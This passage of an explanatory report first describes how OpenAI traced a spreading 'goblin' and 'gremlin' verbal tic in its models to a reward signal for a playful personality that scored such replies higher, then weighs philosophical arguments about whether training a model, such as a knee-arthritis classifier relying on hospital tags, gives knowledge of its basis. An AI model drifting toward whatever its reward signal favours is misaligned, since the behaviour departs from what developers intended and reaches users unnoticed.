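The setting's instructions could explain some of this, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to examine replies that its models had written during reinforcement learning. It compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the replies with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

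Comparing replies to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. But replies with goblins may also be more playful in other ways, which the signal was meant to reward. To test whether the word itself raised the score, OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with an ordinary noun in the same reply and scored it again, but the post does not mention such a test.

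OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt included the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 40 per thousand replies with the instructions, they would rise from about 1 to 4 per thousand without them. Controlled studies of fine-tuning have also found that behaviour learned with one prompt can appear with others.

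The habit could then reinforce itself, because developers reuse some of a model's replies as examples for later fine-tuning. Rewarded replies that mentioned goblins could teach the next model to mention them more often. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

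Withdrawing the Nerdy setting reduced GPT-5.4's use of creature words, but GPT-5.5 never had the setting and still used them more, so the habit had evidently become part of the model. OpenAI removed the reward signal, filtered creature words out of its training data and instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to use them. The post gives no figures for a model trained after these changes, so it doesn't show whether removing the signal prevents the habit. Such a result would be the most direct evidence that the signal caused it.

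Outsiders can confirm parts of this account. Users had noticed the creatures for months, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction against them was public in Codex's files before OpenAI explained it. Anyone with access to the models could also count goblins in their output with and without a playful prompt. But only OpenAI can examine the reward scores and the training data, and it chose which figures to publish. To test its claim about the cause, outside researchers would need OpenAI to give them the reward signal or retrain a model without it.

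## Philosophical arguments: does shaping a model give knowledge of its basis

OpenAI could trace the goblins to a reward signal because it had trained the models and kept the records. People who shape a model therefore seem to know something about it that outsiders do not. Whether they know its basis depends partly on experiments and partly on what counts as knowing why a model gives its outputs, a question philosophers of science have debated.

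### The argument from control

Suppose the developer of the knee classifier crops the hospital tags off the training films and retrains the model. They paste tags onto 300 new films, and no output changes. Whenever a heatmap highlights something outside the joint, they correct the model and check it again. They might then argue as follows:

1. The developer chose training data in which the suspected shortcuts do not help to predict arthritis.
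2. The developer tested the trained model for reliance on each suspected shortcut and found none.
3. Whenever a test or a heatmap exposed a wrong feature, the developer corrected the model and tested it again.
4. The model still diagnoses arthritis accurately, so it must rely on something in the films.
5. Apart from the narrowed joint, no feature is left that could account for this accuracy.
6. Therefore the developer knows that the model relies on the narrowed joint and nothing else, although nobody can read this from its weights.

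The developer can document the choice of data, the tests, the corrections and the accuracy. The argument then depends on eliminating every other feature, so its strength depends on how complete the list of rival features is. This makes its conclusion the hardest to support of the three claims about a basis. Training data cannot even show which feature a model ought to use, and people in blind tests often missed features they had no reason to suspect.

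To see what elimination achieves, suppose the developer assumes that the model relies on just one feature and gives each possibility the probability below. The tests then rule out every shortcut on the list.

| The model relies on | Before the tests | After the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The narrowed joint | 50% | 71% |
| A shortcut on the developer's list | 30% | 0% |
| A shortcut nobody has listed | 20% | 29% |

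The tests raise the probability that the model relies on the joint, but they raise the probability that it relies on an unlisted shortcut in the same proportion. The developer can be 95% confident in the joint after testing only if they thought the joint at least 19 times as likely as an unlisted shortcut beforehand.

The 300 unchanged outputs are good evidence for a weaker claim, that the model seldom, if ever, relies on the tag in similar films. But this evidence comes from testing the model, not from training it, so a hospital that bought the classifier could learn just as much by running the same test.

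The experiments with random seeds also count against the idea that control itself gives knowledge of the basis. D'Amour and colleagues had the same control over every copy of their language model, so they could not work out from how they had trained the copies which ones relied most on gender.

Having trained the model does help the developer decide what to test, because the training records show which shortcuts the model could have learned. If every film came from the same scanner, for instance, the model cannot have learned from those films that one scanner is associated with arthritis. An outsider without the records would have to consider that possibility.

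### Two kinds of opacity

A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data produced its parameters, the numbers set during training. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, attribute the second definition to Søgaard (2023).

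A model can have either kind of opacity without the other. A classifier might store, for each of many image properties, how often that property occurs in films with and without arthritis. Anyone can check one of these numbers by counting films. A person can also follow how the classifier reaches a diagnosis if it uses three properties, but not if it uses a million. A tiny network might have only two weights, one for the joint and one for the tag. Its diagnoses are easy to follow, but its weights result from thousands of small updates that may depend on the order of the films.

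| Model | Can experts say why it gives an output? | Can experts say how the data produced its parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts for three properties | yes | yes |
| Counts for a million properties | no | yes |
| Network with two weights | yes | no |
| Large neural network | no | no |

The developer's choice of data reduces training-opacity a little. If reliance on the tag is low in ten training runs with cropped films and high in ten runs with uncropped ones, the developer knows that cropping lowered it. They still cannot say how a particular film changed a particular weight.

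Editing the inputs reduces inference-opacity a little. If widening the joint space in a film changes the diagnosis to "no arthritis", the developer learns one thing that the diagnosis depends on. Many such edits can support a general statement about the joint, but they do not fully explain how the model turns films into diagnoses. The argument from control requires that full explanation, or at least a complete list of the features in it, but most of the argument's premises describe how the developer trained and corrected the model.

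### Full access to the training process

A developer could reduce training-opacity further by saving every weight after every update. Stein and Raidl argue that even this full access would not bring understanding. They define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how a network's weights develop and of the phenomena that appear during training. One example is grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples begins to do well on new ones only after much more training. Researchers have had to work hard to explain such effects, even with complete access to the networks.

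Stein and Raidl compare training with complex systems in nature. The weights are the state of the system, the training algorithm determines how that state changes, and the training data are the system's environment. Stein and Raidl identify three properties that make this process hard to understand: small differences in the initial weights can lead to very different results, each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced (feedback), and the process is sensitive to the training data.

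The first two properties can affect a model's basis. In an invented example, a network has one weight for the joint and one for the tag. Each weight grows at a rate equal to its square, and training stops when either weight reaches 1.

| Initial weight on the joint | Initial weight on the tag | Final weight on the joint | Final weight on the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
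| 0.011 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The initial weights differ by only 10%, but one final weight is ten times the other. The developer can calculate the outcome of this example in advance, but for a network with millions of interacting weights, they generally have to run the training to find out.

According to Stein and Raidl, these properties are so basic to how networks learn that removing them would fundamentally change the learning process. Some of the opacity may therefore be permanent. They also expect a better understanding of learning would help explain the finished model, since training produces it.

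Their analysis is a good reason not to infer a model's basis from how it was trained, but it does not undermine measurements of the finished model, because a developer can find out that an output depends on the joint without knowing how this came about. On this view, the developer of the knee classifier could use repeated training runs to support the claim that cropping the films lowers reliance on the tag, and could report what their tests found in the finished model. They could not claim to understand why this training run produced a model with this basis.

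### Sullivan on link uncertainty

A developer who does not understand a model might still use it to understand something else, such as a disease. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that opacity as such does not prevent this. In her view, the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent.

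Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent people of two races. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and after enough moves the board becomes segregated. Researchers can see that mild preferences could produce segregation without following each coin or knowing whether the model runs on a computer or a real board. To explain segregation in an actual city, however, they need evidence that such preferences influence where people there move.

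Sullivan thinks opacity prevents understanding when people know only a model's inputs and outputs. But developers of a neural network also know how they trained and validated it, and saliency maps (heatmaps of the kind used in correction cycles) indicate roughly which parts of an image matter. She holds that this high-level knowledge is enough to make understanding possible if the link between the model and the phenomenon is strong.

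She supports this by comparing three models that she considers equally opaque.

| Model | Evidence for the link | What the model can provide, according to Sullivan |
|---|---|---|
| Detects melanoma in photographs of skin | Strong, because doctors already use a mole's appearance to decide whether to investigate | Understanding of why a mole needs medical attention |
| Deep Patient, which predicts 78 medical conditions from health records | Partial | Possible explanations and hypotheses for further research |
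| Predicts sexual orientation from pictures on dating websites | Very weak, because grooming and photographic habits affect the result | No understanding of the origins of sexual orientation |

Deep Patient had unexpected difficulty predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suggested this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients are tested does not help predict who will develop it. Sullivan concludes that the model partly tracks doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, so it seems to rely on what this report calls a shortcut.

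The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but it cannot show that opacity is irrelevant. All three models are equally opaque, so a more transparent melanoma model might still provide more understanding.

Evidence that a feature is predictive also does not show that a model relies on it. Doctors know that the appearance of a mole can indicate cancer, but the network studied by Rieger and colleagues recognised many benign lesions from coloured patches beside them. Similarly, radiologists have good reason to associate a narrowed joint with arthritis, but this links the knee classifier to the disease only if the classifier relies on the joint.

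On Sullivan's view, the developer could use the classifier to understand why certain knees count as arthritic. The evidence would be the medical research on joint narrowing, the developer's knowledge of how they trained and validated the model, and heatmaps that highlight the joint. The heatmaps are the weakest evidence, given the false alarms and missed shortcuts in the blind tests. Tests with edited films would support Sullivan's position better, because they directly measure what the model depends on.

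### Whether this is enough for explanation

Critics of Sullivan's view reply that whether an opaque model provides understanding depends on how much "understanding" requires. Such a model can make accurate predictions, suggest a possible explanation or give researchers an idea to investigate. If any of these counts as understanding, developers can have it without knowing much about the model. Explaining why something actually happens requires more, because a model can predict correctly for the wrong reason. For example, a classifier that detects knee arthritis from hospital tags might be very accurate without explaining anything about the knee.

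The critics also question how well developers know what a network computes. A programmer can ignore how a computer calculates factorials because a short rule gives the right answer for every number, but nobody has such a rule for recognising arthritis. Developers cannot check every possible image either, since there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white pictures of just 28 × 28 pixels. Heatmaps do not solve this problem because each describes the model's response to a single image.

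The reply's strongest point is that opacity and link uncertainty are not independent. To learn whether the classifier's accuracy comes from the joint or the tag, the developer has to find out which features it relies on. That knowledge about the model is also the missing evidence for the link. These critics would let the developer claim that the classifier predicts doctors' diagnoses well on films like those tested, but they would require evidence that it is right for reasons related to the disease before the developer used it to explain the diagnoses.

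Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan overstates how much machine-learning models contribute to explanation. Such models reveal that some things carry information about others. She thinks our understanding is limited by what she calls mechanism uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the causal mechanisms behind these relationships. She compares the models with phenomenological models, which have empirical support but do not provide a deeper explanation. An example of a phenomenological model would be a formula that accurately describes how aftershocks become rarer after an earthquake without explaining why.

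This fits the knee classifier well. In the developer's data, the tag and the narrowed joint both carry information about arthritis, but through different mechanisms. Arthritis narrows the joint by wearing away cartilage, whereas the tag is informative only because one hospital treated many of the arthritic patients. On Jensen's account, the developer could claim, based on the model's accuracy, to have found information about arthritis in the films. To claim to know why that information is there, the developer would need evidence from medicine and from the hospital's records. Knowing the model's entire basis would not be enough, because a list of features does not include the mechanisms that connect them to the disease.

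Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare machine-learning models with phenomenological models. They argue that building the models is mostly independent of theories in the field that uses them. The same procedure could train a model to classify knees or birds. But developers often use such theories when they correct a model. Physicians in the COVID-19 project recognised a child's shoulder bones because they knew how bones grow. These corrections can therefore bring medical knowledge into training, but only about features that someone has noticed.

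### Checking the result independently

Scientists can sometimes avoid the question of a model's basis. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses the distinction between the context of discovery, in which people arrive at an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is correct. He argues that opacity need not matter if a model contributes only to discovery.

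One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between certain geometric properties of a knot and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Gradients then indicated that three of the geometric quantities mattered most. The mathematicians used these to formulate a conjecture, constructed knots that violated it, and revised it into a theorem. For any hyperbolic knot K,

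|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where σ(K) is the signature, slope(K) comes from the quantities that the gradients picked out, vol(K) and inj(K) are further geometric properties, and c is a constant. The theorem has a proof that does not depend on the network. If the gradients had misrepresented what the network used, the theorem would still be true.

In the other example, the best existing theory predicted the locations of aftershocks with an AUC of 0.583, only slightly better than guessing, while a neural network reached 0.85. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs, and nobody could verify that the network represented them. Duede argues that this does not matter because the improved theory has its own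 support, including its fit with physical principles and its better predictions.

These examples make a convincing case that opaque models can help people discover things, but they do not show that anyone knew the models' bases. The scientists did not need that knowledge because they had another way to check the result. Duede says that opacity does matter when people treat a model's output as a finding or use it to make an important decision, as in medical diagnosis. He thinks good results on held-out data usually fall short of the justification that scientific fields require.

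For the knee classifier, the answer therefore depends on how it is used. Suppose it gives high scores to some patients whose joints look normal. A researcher could examine these films, suspect an early sign of arthritis in the bone, and follow the patients to see who develops the disease. Duede would let the researcher claim to have discovered a new sign, on the evidence of that study. If the model had been responding to a tag, the study would probably fail, and the researcher would lose time but not accept a false claim. Duede would not let a developer treat the classifier's diagnosis as justified just because the classifier did well on held-out films. A doctor could check each film independently, but the justification would then come from the doctor's reading.

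### Answering for an opaque instrument

People often rely on a classifier because they trust its developer. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, asks whether such trust is justified. Scientists depend on one another's work and cannot check all of it, so many philosophers hold that modern science requires trust between people who can take responsibility for what they do. A scientist who uses an instrument she does not understand can trust its designers, provided they understand it.

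Koskinen argues that this arrangement fails with many AI systems. She uses Paul Humphreys's idea of essential epistemic opacity, which applies when human limitations make it impossible for a person to know everything relevant to how a process reaches its result. The developers of such a system are in the same position as its users, so nobody can take "full, informed responsibility" for it.

An obvious response is that developers can test the system. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists may rely on an opaque computation if validation, past performance and expert knowledge show it to be consistently reliable. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do well, but objects that their argument justifies only reliance on a machine, whereas the usual account of science requires trust in a person who has the relevant knowledge.

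Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen expects too much of a responsible person. He distinguishes two meanings of taking responsibility for a system:

- The person fully understands how the system works internally.
- The person can design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

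Peters thinks that Koskinen relies on the first meaning and that the second is enough. Parents are commonly liable for the damage a three-year-old causes, even though they do not fully understand why the child behaves as it does. Researchers do not fully understand their own thinking either, and science deals with this through training, replication and outside checks. Peters adds that requiring full understanding could excuse companies from responsibility for products they chose to build and sell.

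He also points out that many scientific models are not opaque, and that simple models often perform as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements. A developer could measure the joint space in each film and use only that number to predict arthritis, and they would know the predictor's only input because they had chosen it. But if an opaque network did the measuring, the developer would still have to ask what the measurement depends on.

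The second meaning of responsibility is close to the argument from control but supports a different conclusion. The example of the parents shows that people can be responsible for behaviour they cannot explain. It does not show that controlling a system reveals why it behaves as it does, and if anything suggests the opposite. The comparison is also incomplete, because a parent's liability determines who pays for the damage, while Koskinen wants to know whom a scientist can trust to have the relevant knowledge.

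Koskinen rejected Peters's position in a response later that year. In his second reply, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) maintains that developers can be responsible for opaque systems and that explanation tools can provide public reasons for the systems' outputs. He notes that any conclusion drawn from observations might be wrong, even when only humans are involved, so requiring full transparency from AI may be too strict. This is a fair objection to demanding certainty, but some uncertainties are much larger than others, and the blind tests give specific reasons to doubt that current explanation tools reliably reveal unsuspected features.

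Koskinen would let the developer of the knee classifier report how they built it and how it performed in tests. She would not let them vouch for it as an engineer vouches for a bridge, because nobody knows everything that affects its diagnoses. Peters would let them vouch for it if they could show that it is reliable and suited to its task. They would need evidence including records of their design decisions, tests under the conditions in which doctors will use the classifier, and independent audits. The developer could meet this standard and still be mistaken about the model's basis. For example, a classifier that relies partly on a patient's age, estimated from the bones, might perform well at every hospital that tests it, because arthritis is more common in older people.
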